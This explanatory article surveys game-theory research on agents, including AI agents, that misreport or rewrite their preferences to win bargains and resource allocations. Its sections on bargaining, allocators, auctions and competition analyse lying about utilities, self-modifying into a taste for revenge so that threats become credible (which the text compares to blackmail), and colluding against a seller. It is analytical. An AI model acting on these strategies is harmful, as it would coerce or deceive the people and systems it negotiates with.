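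This kind of lying helps the more risk-averse agent. In an example from Gómez, one agent is risk-averse and the other is risk-neutral, and honest reports give the risk-averse agent a third of the goods. When both can lie, the risk-averse agent claims to be risk-neutral and gets half. The other agent can't gain by lying because it is already as willing to take risks as the rules allow.

Gómez sees no reason for a lying agent to claim only risk-averse preferences, and analyzes a game that allows any increasing utility function. If the two claims make the set of possible deals non-convex, a coin toss decides who gets everything. In this game, agents no longer have a single best claim. Any efficient split can be an equilibrium as long as each agent, by its true preferences, likes it at least as much as the coin toss. In the example, the risk-averse agent can end up with anything from a quarter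 to half of the goods.

Whoever can commit to a claim first gets to choose among these equilibria. This works because the Nash solution gives each agent at least half the utility it claims it would get from having everything, a property that Gómez traces to the economist Joel Sobel. A claim therefore acts as a minimum demand. If an agent reports a function that reaches half its maximum only when it has three-quarters of the goods, the other side must either give it three-quarters or go to the coin toss. A square-root agent will accept just a quarter, because a quarter is worth as much to it as the coin toss.

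The same property limits what A can achieve by actually changing its attitude to risk. A risk-neutral B always gets at least half the money on average, so A can't get more than half. If B is risk-averse, A can gain from some love of risk. When B has a square-root utility function, A gets two-thirds if it is risk-neutral ($a = 1$) and three-quarters, the most it can get, at $a = 1.5$. At $a = 4$, the two agents do best with a lottery again, and A's average share falls to 57 percent, which is less than it would get if it were risk-neutral.

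With several goods to divide, an agent can also lie about which ones it prefers. In *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, Sobel (1981) let two agents report any increasing utility function that isn't risk-loving, along with a rule for breaking ties. He found that some equilibria of this reporting game match the outcome of a fair market, where the agents have equal budgets and face the same prices. Each agent in that market buys the bundle it truly likes best, without asking for more of any good than exists, and prices make the purchases add up to what is available. Any such division is an equilibrium under a class of bargaining rules that includes both Nash's and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule.

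In this setting, no single claim is best against everything the other side might do, and some equilibria are wasteful. In *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, Kıbrıs (2002) extends the market result to more than two agents and to public goods, but warns that manipulation can leave the agents with a division they would all trade for another.

### From lying to changing

These results apply to self-modification to the extent that B responds to a new utility function as it would to a false report. In a distortion game, we judge each agent's outcome by its true utilities, just as we judge an altered agent's outcome by its baseline preferences. If B accepts the utility function that A presents, the deal is the same whether A has adopted the function or only claims it. Multiplying the function by a positive constant therefore doesn't help A in either case. If A can choose only among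 risk-averse and risk-neutral functions, it does best to become risk-neutral.

The limits on what agents may claim are harder to apply to self-modifying agents. Kıbrıs interprets the ban on risk-loving reports to mean that everybody knows the agents are risk-averse. An arbitrator could also refuse to accept other reports. Neither restricts an agent that can write any function into its own preference representation. More importantly, the single-good games assume that both agents would accept any positive share rather than get nothing. A's insistence on $80 breaks that assumption, which lets A push a risk-neutral B down to $20. No change in A's attitude to risk could do that.

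A false report and a real change also have different consequences after the bargain. Suppose A has a square-root utility function and wants to bargain as if it were risk-neutral. If it lies, it collects its half of the $100 and goes back to acting cautiously. If it really changes, it will then stake its $50 on an even chance of $101 or nothing if offered the gamble. Its original self would have valued that gamble at about $25 and turned it down. A real change is worthwhile only if the gain from the bargain outweighs the losses from all the later decisions the agent makes with its new preferences.

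Pretending to have a preference and actually having it also differ when the other side doesn't give in. In a distortion game, a rule always turns the reports into an outcome, so nobody has to decide whether to walk away. In a negotiation, two agents that only pretend to need $80 can both back down and still split the money. If both really need $80, neither backs down and both get nothing, which is the 0/0 result in the table.

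### Refusing low offers

An agent that refuses every offer below some minimum can gain far more than one that only becomes bolder, but only if the minimum is above what it would have got otherwise. If A refuses anything under $40, the Nash solution still gives A $50, because the refusal rules out only splits that the agents weren't going to choose. If A refuses anything under $80, the Nash solution gives A $80, because that is the acceptable share at which the product $x(100-x)$ is largest.

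Lotteries complicate this as well. Suppose A gives a utility of $-k$ to any deal worth less than $80 to it. B can propose that with probability $t$ it keeps the whole $100, and that otherwise A gets $80. The product of their gains is then

$$\big(80(1-t) - kt\big)\big(20 + 80t\big).$$

If $k$ is 1, this is largest at $t \approx 0.37$, so A agrees to a gamble that brings it only about $50 on average. Any negative number is enough to make A refuse a guaranteed $79, but the best bargain is a guaranteed $80 only if $k$ is at least 240, and the $-1000$ in A's rewritten function is more than enough for that. A mild distaste for small shares would gain A almost nothing if B offered the gamble.

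A can also leave the value of every deal unchanged and make the lack of a deal less painful. Suppose it rewrites itself so that it minds walking out no more than it would mind settling for $60. The Nash solution now maximizes

$$(x - 60)(100 - x),$$

which again gives A $80. In general, an A that values no deal as much as $d$ dollars gets $(100+d)/2$. This A would accept $61 if it had to, so its preferences are less rigid than those of an A that refuses anything below $80.

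That flexibility is valuable when A doesn't know how good B's alternatives are. Say that B could earn $r$ dollars elsewhere if the talks fail, where $r$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50. A has to choose its preferences before it learns $r$, but both agents know $r$ when they bargain. Leaving lotteries aside, A's average results, in real dollars, are as follows:

| A's preferences | Chance of a deal | A's average take |
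|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 100% | $37.50 |
| Refuses anything under $50 | 100% | $50 |
| Refuses anything under $80 | 40% | $32 |
| Values no deal as much as $60 | 80% | $56 |

The change that brought A $80 when B had no alternative now leaves A worse off than if it hadn't changed itself. B can offer A $80 only if B's own alternative is worth $20 or less, and otherwise there is no deal. If A has only stopped minding failure, it settles for less when B has a good alternative, so it loses fewer deals. It still gets no money in a fifth of cases, even though it now values failure as if it were worth $60.

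The numbers are invented, and a different range for $r$ would change the ranking. More generally, Miller and colleagues think we should be very unsure how an AI would alter its utility function to get better deals, because they don't know what negotiations it will expect to face or what it will learn about negotiating.

### A taste for carrying out threats

A can also gain by making failure worse for B. Nash's 1950 model leaves this out, because it assumes that neither bargainer can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. Suppose instead that if talks failed, A could spend $10 to make B lose $60. As in the revenge example, an unaltered A would have no reason to follow through, and B knows this.

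Now let A rewrite itself to enjoy hurting B after a failed negotiation, by just enough to make up for the $10. No deal is still worth zero to A by its new preferences, but it is worth $-60$ to B. The Nash solution maximizes

$$x\,(100 - x + 60),$$

so A gets $80. If A enjoys revenge three times as much, as though it were worth $30, then no deal is worth $20 to it and its share rises to $90. The taste for revenge now helps in two ways, because failure has become less painful for A as well as more painful for B.

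The new desire has to be specific to B's refusal. Miller and colleagues point out that a blackmailer's victim should believe that harm will follow if, and only if, it refuses to comply. If A enjoyed hurting B regardless, it would do so even after a successful deal, and B would have no reason to pay.

Miller and colleagues find A's refusal to take less than $80 close to blackmail too, but they can't easily distinguish it from a barista's refusal to hand over a coffee for less than $3.95. One difference between A's refusal and the threat is what happens if the two sides don't agree. With the refusal, the worst that can happen to B is that it leaves with nothing, as if it had never met A. With the threat, B can end up $60 poorer than if they had never met. A failed threat is also worse for A by its baseline preferences, since it has spent $10 on revenge that its original self didn't want.

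## How altered preferences change a division of shared resources

Sometimes an allocator divides a shared resource among agents, without any bargaining. For example, a scheduler might hand out computing time in a data center, or a program might divide a company's budget among its AI agents. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) lists computing power, private datasets and priority slots for tasks among the resources that AI agents may have to share. The allocator collects information about what each agent wants and picks the division that scores best by some formula. B can't hold out or walk away in this setting, so A's gain from altering its preferences depends on the formula.

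### Adding up utilities

Suppose that A gets a fraction $x$ of the computing time and B gets the rest. The allocator maximizes the sum of their utilities, which are

$$w_1 \log x + w_2 \log(1-x).$$

The logarithms mean that extra time is worth less to an agent the more it already has. Setting the derivative to zero, as in the bargain between agents with different attitudes to risk, gives

$$x = \frac{w_1}{w_1+w_2}.$$

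If both weights are 1, each agent gets half. If A raises its weight to 9, it gets 9/10. The change only multiplies A's utilities by nine, which would have no effect under the Nash bargaining solution. It changes the division here because the allocator adds A's utilities to B's as if they were in the same unit.

Diminishing returns limit how much A can take. To get a share $s$ of the computing time, A needs a weight $s/(1-s)$ times as large as B's, so getting 99 percent requires a weight 99 times B's. If both agents valued computing time linearly, a weight 1.01 times B's would be enough for A to get all of it. Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, points out that an agent that reports the highest utility for every item would also get every item. An allocator that tries to help whoever is worst off instead favors the agent with the lowest utilities.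 If both agents value time linearly and A divides its utilities by nine, this allocator gives A nine-tenths of the time to bring it level with B.

Who sets the weights therefore matters a great deal. According to *Ad Auctions for LLMs via Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024), maximizing a weighted product of utilities (equivalently, the weighted sum of their logarithms) gives the same result as a market in which each agent's budget matches its weight. A weight of 9 is thus like having nine times B's budget. *Enabling Long-term Fairness in Dynamic Resource Allocation* (2022) interprets the weights as bargaining power. *Differentiated End-to-End Internet Services using a Weighted Proportional Fair Sharing TCP*, which is about sharing network capacity, treats them as charges, so an agent would have to pay more to raise its weight.

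Another way to stop A from setting its own weight is to give every agent the same budget. Tomašev and colleagues suggest this for AI agents that bid for shared resources on behalf of their users, an idea they take from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. They aim to pass his envy test, which requires that no user prefer another user's resources and leftover currency to their own. If A starts to want computing time nine times as much, it still has only its original budget. It can get more time by spending less on other things, but that is a loss by its baseline preferences.

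Even with equal budgets, an agent can sometimes gain by misstating its needs. *Multi-resource fairness* (2014) notes that when the allocator maximizes an unweighted sum of logarithms over several resources, a user can get more by overstating how much it needs of a resource that isn't its main one. Suppose agents A and B share one unit of processor time and one unit of memory. Each unit of A's work takes one unit of processor time and half a unit of memory, while each unit of B's work takes half a unit of processor time and one of memory. Both agents then complete two-thirds of a unit of work. If A claims to need two-thirds of a unit of memory instead of half, its output rises to three-quarters and B's falls to one-half. A's claim leaves less memory for B, so B does less work and uses less processor time, which goes to A.

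This would also work if A rewrote its program so that it really used the extra memory. It would complete more work than before by becoming less efficient. But if A raised its memory needs too far, to one full unit, both agents would complete only half a unit of work.

### Putting every agent on the same scale

The usual repair for inflated utilities is to rescale them before adding them up. *Robust Sparse Voting* (2022) describes a popular method called min-max normalization, which gives an agent's worst option the value 0 and its best option the value 1:

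$$\hat{u}(x) = \frac{u(x) - \min u}{\max u - \min u}.$$

If A multiplies its utilities by nine, the nine cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Aziz compares rescaling to giving each voter one vote and says it stops agents from overshadowing others by reporting extremely high utilities.

However, A can still change the shape of its utility function. Suppose it rewrites itself so that any share of at least 80 percent satisfies it completely and anything less is worthless to it. Its utilities already run from 0 to 1, so the rescaling doesn't change them. If B values computing time linearly, giving A 80 percent produces a total utility of $1 + 0.2 = 1.2$. Giving A less produces at most 1.0, when B gets everything, so the allocator gives A 80 percent. Without the change, both agents would have had linear utilities, every split would have produced the same total,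 and an allocator that breaks ties evenly would have given A half.

A demand for 99 percent would also work, because the total would be 1.01, which is still more than 1.0. Large demands are riskier in a bigger group whose other members have diminishing returns. If A shares the time with four agents that have square-root utility functions, meeting its demand for 80 percent gives a total of 1.89. The four could reach a total of 2 by splitting all the time equally among themselves, so A gets nothing. A would have received 74 percent if it had demanded only that much.

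We could choose a different common scale. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, quote Amartya Sen's objection that other scales look just as fair as one from 0 to 1. For example, every agent's utilities could start at 0 and add up to the same total across all the options. MacAskill and colleagues prefer to give all agents' utilities the same variance, a measure of how widely they are spread. The table below applies the three methods to A and a linear B, treating every possible split as equally likely when calculating averages and variances. The allocator picks the division with the highest total.

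| Scaling method | A demands 80% and gets it | A demands 90% and gets it | B gets everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same range, 0 to 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Same average, starting from 0 | 5.4 | 10.2 | 2.0 |
| Same variance | 3.19 | 3.68 | 3.46 |

Sen's alternative favors A even more, because an agent satisfied by only a few options gets a very high score for each of them. Under equal variance, A gets nothing if it demands 80 percent, but a demand for 90 percent succeeds. A can therefore still gain under this method, though it needs to know more about B first.

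MacAskill and colleagues also recommend scaling an agent's utilities across all the decisions it might face, instead of separately for each one. If A then changed its preferences to gain influence over the computing time, it would lose influence over something else. This scaling would be hard to apply in practice, because an allocator would rarely know how important one decision is to an agent compared with all the others.

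According to the blog post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, every method of scaling utility functions can reward lying unless it leaves some mutual improvement unused or simply obeys one party. In some situations, an agent's original utility function is better satisfied if a different one replaces it before the scaling, and a self-modifying agent can make that replacement. The post adds that scaling to equal variance offers some resistance to this when an agent doesn't know what the others want. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) finds that equal variance can also leave one party expecting to lose by cooperating.

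### Utility monsters and super-beneficiaries

Adding up utilities also raises a moral question, because some beings might really benefit more than others from the same resources. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined "utility monsters", which gain far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. He used them to object to utilitarianism, which seems to require everyone else to give up everything for the monsters.

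Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that digital minds could fit this description. They prefer the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. For example, a mind running on fast hardware might live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. They use "super-patient" for a being whose interests would count for more because it had a higher moral status than humans.

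How much a super-beneficiary should get depends on the shape of its utility function. *A Bestiary of Utility Monsters* (Barta, 2021) distinguishes a monster whose benefit from each extra unit stays high forever, and which therefore takes everything, from one whose benefit falls as it gets more. The second kind loses priority once somebody else would gain more from the next unit. Barta finds this acceptable, since we already give more food to taller people and more medical care to the seriously injured. An agent with a weight of 9 and a logarithmic utility function would be of the second kind, provided the 9 reflected a real difference in how much it benefited.

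If A has only multiplied its utilities by nine, the bigger numbers are not evidence that it benefits more than B. Its demand for 80 percent is a real change, but it makes A worse at turning resources into satisfaction, because A no longer gets any value from receiving half the computing time. To become a super-beneficiary in this way, A would have had to make itself easier to satisfy, like the mind in one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples that only wants there to be at least fourteen stars.

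An altered agent might still have a claim to the larger share. Suppose that unsatisfied desires are bad for A, and that agent C has always needed 80 percent of the resources. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) tentatively proposes that two beings with the same functionality and conscious experience have the same moral status, however they came into existence. If A is now just like C, its frustration seems to matter as much as C's. A may not even have chosen the change, since Bostrom and Shulman expect that others could reprogram digital minds without their consent.

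One reply is that preferences alone may not determine how well an agent's life is going. Shulman and Bostrom note that some theories of well-being ignore unreasonable desires, or count only those that the agent itself endorses. An agent that edits its desires could also make itself endorse them, so the second requirement wouldn't exclude much. The philosopher Daniel Hausman reached a stronger conclusion, which Weintraub summarizes in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. He argued that preferences can be compared only on a scale from 0 to 1, that this scale is unfair, and that well-being therefore can't consist in getting what one prefers. Weintraub rejects Hausman's reasons for the first step and thinks that the argument, if it worked, would also undermine other plausible accounts of what is good for people.

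A more practical reason to refuse is that if the allocator gives A 80 percent because A made itself need that much, other agents have a reason to do the same. Bostrom and Shulman's principle doesn't rule out a refusal, because they don't think equal moral status always requires equal treatment. They suggest, for instance, that society might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies so that people have less reason to make them. Shulman and Bostrom similarly propose that somebody who duplicates themselves might have to share their vote with the copies. By the same reasoning, A would have to meet its new needs out of its old share.

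This last argument is convincing when an agent has altered itself to get more, but much less so when somebody else altered it. It also gives no reason to turn C away. To apply it, the allocator would need a trustworthy record of each agent's past preferences. If A suffers because of the change, the allocator could also offer to restore A's baseline preferences, which would relieve the suffering without taking anything from B.

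### Rules that reward honest reports

An allocator can avoid judging where preferences came from if it uses a strategy-proof rule, which means that reporting one's true preferences is always best, whatever the others report. Such a rule also removes the gain from altering them. To see why, let $f(r_A, r_B)$ be the outcome, including any payments, when the agents report $r_A$ and $r_B$. If A's baseline utility function is $u$, strategy-proofness means that

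$$u\big(f(u, r_B)\big) \ge u\big(f(m, r_B)\big)$$

for every report $m$ that A could make. Now suppose that A replaces $u$ with $u'$. The altered agent does best to report $u'$ honestly, so the outcome is $f(u', r_B)$. But $u'$ is one of the reports that the unaltered A could have made, and the inequality covers all of them. Setting $m = u'$ gives

$$u\big(f(u, r_B)\big) \ge u\big(f(u', r_B)\big),$$

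so A does at least as well, by its baseline preferences, if it leaves itself alone.

A second-price auction is the best-known example. Each agent submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose that an hour of computing time is worth 10 to A and that a rival bids 12. The unaltered A bids 10, loses and pays nothing. If A rewrites itself to value the hour at 15, it bids 15, wins and pays 12. It gains 3 by its new preferences but loses 2 by its baseline preferences. If the rival had bid less than 10, A would have won at the same price without the change, and if the rival had bid more than 15, A would have lost anyway. The change therefore affects the outcome only when the rival bids between 10 and 15, and A then pays more than the hour is worth by its baseline preferences.

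In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that, for a wide range of problems, the only strategy-proof rules are dictatorships. A rule is strategy-proof if honest reporting is always best, and it is a dictatorship if it always follows the same agent's ranking. The result covers any rule that doesn't use chance, could choose any of three or more outcomes, and lets agents rank those outcomes in any way.

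This result doesn't apply to the auction because the auction assumes that agents prefer to pay less and don't care what others pay. The auction also requires that payments count as losses under an agent's baseline preferences. If A bids with credits that expire at the end of the day and have no other use, those preferences may not count spending 12 credits as a loss, in which case nothing stops A from overbidding.

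Some division problems can be solved without giving agents a reason to lie about their preferences. *Designing Truthful Mechanisms for Asymptotic Fair Division* (2025) describes a strategy-proof way to divide a large number of goods among agents with different weights, so that with high probability no agent envies another after adjusting for weight. An agent's weight affects its share but not its best bids. The weights therefore have to come from somewhere other than the agent's own preferences, or A could raise its weight to 9 again.

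Even a strategy-proof rule protects only against agents that act alone. Suppose the hour is worth 10 to A and 12 to B. If both bid honestly, B wins, pays 10 and gains 2, while A gains nothing. If A agrees to bid zero, B pays nothing and can give A half of the 10 it saves. To make its promise to pay A credible, B could rewrite itself to hate breaking promises, as in Miller and colleagues' example of the AI and Alice. Each agent would then be 5 better off by its baseline preferences, at the seller's expense. Bostrom and Shulman warn that AI could make collusion easier in general.

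The proof also assumes that A can affect the outcome only through its report. *Dominant Resource Fairness with Meta-Types* (2020) notes that earlier work on resource sharing let agents act strategically only by misreporting their demands. But an agent with visible preferences can also influence what others do before they report. Suppose preparing a bid costs B 1. If B expects A to bid 10, it enters the auction, wins and gains $12 - 10 - 1 = 1$. If B can see that A has rewritten itself to bid 15, it expects to lose and stays out. A then wins unopposed, pays nothing and gains 10 by its baseline preferences. If B had entered anyway and bid 12, A would have lost 2.

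## What happens when every agent can alter its preferences

If A can rewrite its preferences before a negotiation, B probably can too. In the $100 split, an agent gains by insisting on $80 only if the other agent hasn't already done the same.

Lecouteux (2017), in *Micro-microfoundations*, describes the 2015 negotiations over Greece's debt in similar terms. Greece could adopt austerity measures, and the European Union could lend it money. Each side wanted the other to give way, but would rather give way itself than see Greece default. The Greek finance minister, Yanis Varoufakis, wrote that the point of the talks was to "forge new motives". Lecouteux suggests that he was trying to convince Europe that Greece now really preferred default to austerity, which would have made lending Europe's best response. Several eurozone governments insisted they would lend only in return for austerity. Greece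 eventually adopted an austerity plan, but only after Varoufakis had resigned.

In other situations, each agent gains by altering its own preferences no matter what the others have done, and they can all end up worse off. Economists have studied this since the 1980s in companies whose owners give their managers goals other than profit.

### Managers with goals other than profit

An owner can gain by having someone else negotiate. On the forum LessWrong, gwillen gives the example of a pizzeria that has run out of the cheaper slices. The owner of a family business might sell you an expensive slice at the lower price, but a cashier at a chain has no authority to, so you pay full price. A commenter adds that handing a negotiation to an agent with different source code seems equivalent to rewriting your own.

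In strategic delegation, the owner changes what the manager wants. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2011), in *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages*, use a version by the economist John Vickers, in which the manager of firm $i$ maximizes

$$T_i = (P-c)\,q_i + a_i q_i.$$

Here $P$ is the price, $c$ is the cost per unit and $q_i$ is the firm's output, so the manager cares about profit plus a bonus of $a_i$ for each unit. Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd developed a similar model in which the manager cares about a mixture of profit and revenue. In both models, the owner still cares only about profit, so profit corresponds to the baseline preferences.

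Suppose that two firms sell the same product and that $P - c = 1 - q_1 - q_2$, so each extra unit lowers the price for both. The owners announce the bonuses, and the managers then choose their outputs at the same time. Manager 1 does best to produce $(1 + a_1 - q_2)/2$, and the same goes for manager 2 with the numbers swapped. Solving the two equations together gives

$$q_1 = \frac{1+2a_1-a_2}{3}, \qquad \text{profit}_1 = \frac{(1+2a_1-a_2)(1-a_1-a_2)}{9}.$$

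If each owner that uses a bonus picks the most profitable one, given what the other firm is doing, the results are as follows:

| | Bonuses | Outputs | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm alters its goal | 0 and 0 | 1/3 and 1/3 | 1/9 and 1/9 |
| Only Firm 1 alters its goal | 1/4 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/4 | 1/8 and 1/16 |
| Both firms alter their goals | 1/5 and 1/5 | 2/5 and 2/5 | 2/25 and 2/25 |

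When only Firm 1 uses a bonus, Firm 2 sees that its rival is eager to produce and cuts its own output to avoid oversupplying the market. Lecouteux points out that by altering its goal in the right way, a firm can do as well as a Stackelberg leader, which sets its output first and leaves the other firm to adjust.

But Firm 2 can use a bonus too. If Firm 1 has a bonus of 1/5, Firm 2 earns about 0.071 with ordinary goals and 0.080 with the same bonus. So both firms alter their goals, and each earns 2/25 (0.080) instead of the 1/9 (about 0.111) it would have earned if neither had. Buyers benefit because total output rises from 2/3 to 4/5 and the price falls.

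The loss grows with the number of firms, from 28 percent of profits with two firms to 88 percent with ten. Each of $n$ identical firms earns $1/(n+1)^2$ with ordinary goals and $n/(n^2+1)^2$ when all of them use bonuses.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos examine managers who act one after another. With two firms, the one whose manager acts first does best to leave its goal unchanged. The other firm uses a bonus of 1/3 and earns 1/12, while the first mover earns 1/18. Without bonuses, the first mover would have earned twice as much as its rival.

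The firms could avoid the joint loss by altering their preferences in a different way. Halpern, Heller and Winter (2023), in *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences*, study agents that can make themselves indifferent between outcomes they used to rank. Suppose each firm comes to regard every profit of 1/8 or more as equally good. If both produce 1/4, each earns exactly 1/8, the most that two equal firms can earn, and neither has a reason to produce more.

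Firm 1 can't do better by altering itself again. If Firm 2 still earns at least 1/8, Firm 1 can earn at most 1/8, because the firms' combined profit never exceeds 1/4. If Firm 2 earns less than 1/8, it goes back to maximizing its profit, and Firm 1 can then earn at most 1/8, the Stackelberg leader's profit. However, the firms may never reach this outcome, since producing 1/3 each remains an equilibrium even after both have become easier to satisfy.

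### Competing on price

The result can reverse if the firms choose prices instead of quantities. Suppose their products are similar but not identical, production costs nothing, and Firm 1 sells $1 - p_1 + p_2/2$ units, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the firms' prices. Firm 2's sales follow the same formula with the prices swapped. With ordinary goals, both firms charge 2/3.

A bonus for each unit sold would now be a mistake, because it would make the manager cut the price and Firm 2 would respond by cutting its own. Firm 1 does better to give its manager a small penalty for each unit sold. The manager charges more, and Firm 2 can then raise its price too. With the best penalties, profits are:

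| | Firm 1 | Firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm alters its goal | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| Only Firm 1 alters its goal | 0.446 | 0.460 |
| Both firms alter their goals | 0.463 | 0.463 |

When only Firm 1 alters its goal, Firm 2 gains more than Firm 1 because Firm 2 can charge slightly less and attract some of Firm 1's customers. Each firm would therefore prefer the other to make the change, but each still profits from making it itself, and this time the buyers are worse off.

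Lecouteux attributes the difference to how a rival responds. A firm gains from being more aggressive in the quantity game because its rival backs off, and from being less aggressive in the price game because its rival does the same. He then lets agents choose how much weight to put on each other's payoffs. He shows that, in symmetric games that meet some technical conditions, they choose negative weights if rivals respond as in the quantity game and positive weights if rivals respond as in the price game. Even with positive weights, agents don't become fully cooperative, because each always gives its own payoff more weight than all the others' combined.

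The $100 split resembles the quantity game, since an unaltered B settles for less when A demands more. Changing the rules under which agents interact may therefore be worthwhile if they can alter their preferences. Lecouteux recommends this for climate treaties. Instead of targets for cutting pollution, he prefers trade sanctions against countries whose pollution rules are laxer than their partners'. Under such sanctions, a country has more reason to tighten its rules when others tighten theirs.

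### Preferences that spread through success

Altered preferences can also become common without anybody choosing them. In 1992, Werner Güth and Menachem Yaari proposed what is now called the indirect evolutionary approach. Agents act on whatever preferences they have, but their material success, such as money or resources, determines how widely those preferences spread. In Güth and Yaari's example, the players know each other's preferences, and a taste for reciprocity survives because others treat its owner better.

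Halpern and colleagues describe one way this could happen. New agents keep joining a population and copy the preferences of an established member, usually a successful one. Suppose the members are firms that meet in random pairs to play the quantity game, and all start with ordinary goals. A newcomer with a bonus of 1/4 earns 1/8 in its meetings while the others mostly earn 1/9, so more newcomers copy it. The process can settle at a bonus of 1/5, where every firm earns only 2/25. If users kept replacing their AI agents with copies of whichever one earned the most, the same thing could happen without any agent rewriting itself.

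The outcome depends largely on whether agents can see each other's preferences. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya proved general results about this in 2007 for agents who meet in random pairs. Their results are easiest to follow in a prisoner's dilemma that Halpern and colleagues use. If both players cooperate, each earns 10, and if both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, it earns 11 and the other gets nothing.

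Suppose no agent can see another's preferences. In a population of cooperators, a newcomer that likes to defect earns 11, and the others can't treat it differently, so its preferences spread. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya show that in this case a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, in which no agent could earn more by changing only its own action. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such equilibrium is mutual defection. Agents may still have unusual preferences, but they behave as if they cared only about their material payoffs.

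If all agents can see each other's preferences, a population of defectors is no longer stable. A few newcomers could defect against the established members, earning 1 like everybody else, and cooperate with each other, earning 10, so their preferences would spread. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya prove that with visible preferences a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that the agents couldn't all earn more by adopting a different shared strategy.

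This result differs from the quantity game, where visible bonuses left both firms worse off, because Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya place no limit on what agents may come to want. A flat bonus makes a manager want to produce more against every rival, so it can't make altered firms hold back only when they meet each other. The preferences that Halpern and colleagues study do let two firms earn 1/8 each. Whether visible alterations help or hurt a group therefore depends partly on which alterations its members can make.

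*The dynamic evolution of preferences* (2007) examines how preferences change over time and gives conditions for predicting which ones last in the long run. It applies the method to overconfidence and to concern for other people's payoffs, and shows how to adapt it when agents observe each other's preferences imperfectly.

### When agents can't see each other clearly

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos cite a 1991 result by Michael Katz that delegation has no value if rivals don't observe the owners' choices. In the quantity game, Firm 2 would then choose its output without knowing Firm 1's bonus. Since Firm 1 couldn't influence that output, it would do best to maximize profit. Katz also doubted that public announcements of managers' pay solve the problem, because they show what a manager received and not the rule that determined it.

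Even a little noise might destroy the advantage. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that an agent that moves first loses the benefit of its commitment if the other agent observes that commitment slightly inaccurately.

Suppose that Firm 1 commits to an output, and that Firm 2 receives a report of it that is occasionally wrong. If Firm 2 is certain that Firm 1 will commit to 1/2, it treats any other report as an error and produces 1/4 regardless. But then Firm 1 could secretly produce 3/8 and earn about 0.141 instead of 0.125. Firm 2 can work this out, so it can't be certain of 1/2. The only predictable outcome is that both produce 1/3, as they would if Firm 1 couldn't commit.

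The same reasoning applies to A and B. If B were sure that A had altered itself, B would concede $80 even when its evidence suggested that A had not. A could then collect the $80 without changing, and so avoid the harm that altered preferences might do it in later decisions.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on considering only pure strategies, in which agents never choose at random. They showed that his game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which agents sometimes choose at random, and that its outcome is close to Stackelberg's when the noise is small. They also proposed a method for choosing between equilibria that favors this one.

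A simplified quantity game shows how it works. Suppose Firm 1 chooses between producing 1/2 and 1/3, Firm 2 chooses between 1/4 and 1/3, and reports of Firm 1's choice are correct 99 percent of the time. In the mixed equilibrium, Firm 1 produces 1/2 with probability 0.99. A report of 1/3 is then equally likely to be true or false, because Firm 1 rarely chooses 1/3 and the report rarely errs. Firm 2 responds to that report by producing 1/3 about half the time, which is just enough to keep Firm 1 from choosing 1/3 more often. Firm 1 earns about 0.1248 on average, almost the full 0.125.

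*Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) reaches a more general but weaker conclusion. Unless the payoffs contain special coincidences such as ties, a game with a small amount of noise has an equilibrium outcome close to at least one outcome that is credible without noise. That outcome may not be the one the leader wanted.

Experiments give little support to Bagwell's prediction that imperfect observation destroys the advantage of moving first. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* tested it by having people play four versions of a game like one of his, varying the quality of the signal. Among experienced players, it found no evidence that the advantage disappeared.

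Making observation costly can have the same effect as noise. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, if the follower has to pay even a small amount to see what the leader has done, the leader earns no more in equilibrium than if nobody could see it. If B already knows what it will find in A's code, it won't pay to look, and if B won't look, A has no reason to make the change. The result applies to competition in quantities and in prices, but it assumes that agents reason perfectly. If they make mistakes, commitment becomes valuable again, which may also help to explain the experiments.

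The outcome also depends on how observation is imperfect. In Bagwell's model, B always receives a report and can dismiss it as an error. In an extension of their model, Halpern and colleagues assume that an agent either sees the other's true preferences or sees nothing, so it can't dismiss what it sees as an error. Their results hold as long as the agent sees the preferences often enough. If the chance of seeing them is close to zero, only the ordinary Nash equilibria remain. So if B usually sees A's preferences and otherwise sees nothing, A may keep an advantage that it would lose in Bagwell's model.

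### Would competition make all agents alike?

Miller and colleagues conjecture that fierce competition could drive AIs to adopt nearly the same utility function. They assume that many AIs compete for limited resources they need to survive, and that an AI slightly less competitive than its nearby peers will die. They also assume that every AI has the same technology and that the AIs don't coordinate to reduce the competition.

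Miller and colleagues divide an AI's utility function into a fraction $p$ that serves to influence other agents and a fraction $1-p$ for everything else the AI cares about. Every day, each AI meets a random partner in a game where they can gain by cooperating. They can reliably cooperate only if each AI's utility function shows that it will cooperate with a partner whose utility function shows the same. Miller and colleagues assume that an AI with a higher $p$ obtains more resources from the game. If many AIs can barely survive, none can survive with a lower $p$ than its rivals, so $p$ approaches 1.

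Miller and colleagues compare this to a classroom example in which Lord Voldemort destroys a starving city's food, then offers to free 70 percent of its people from the need to eat, choosing those who have mutilated themselves the most. Competition pushes nearly everybody either to accept death or to mutilate themselves almost to the point of death. They stress that convergence to a single utility function is only a possibility.

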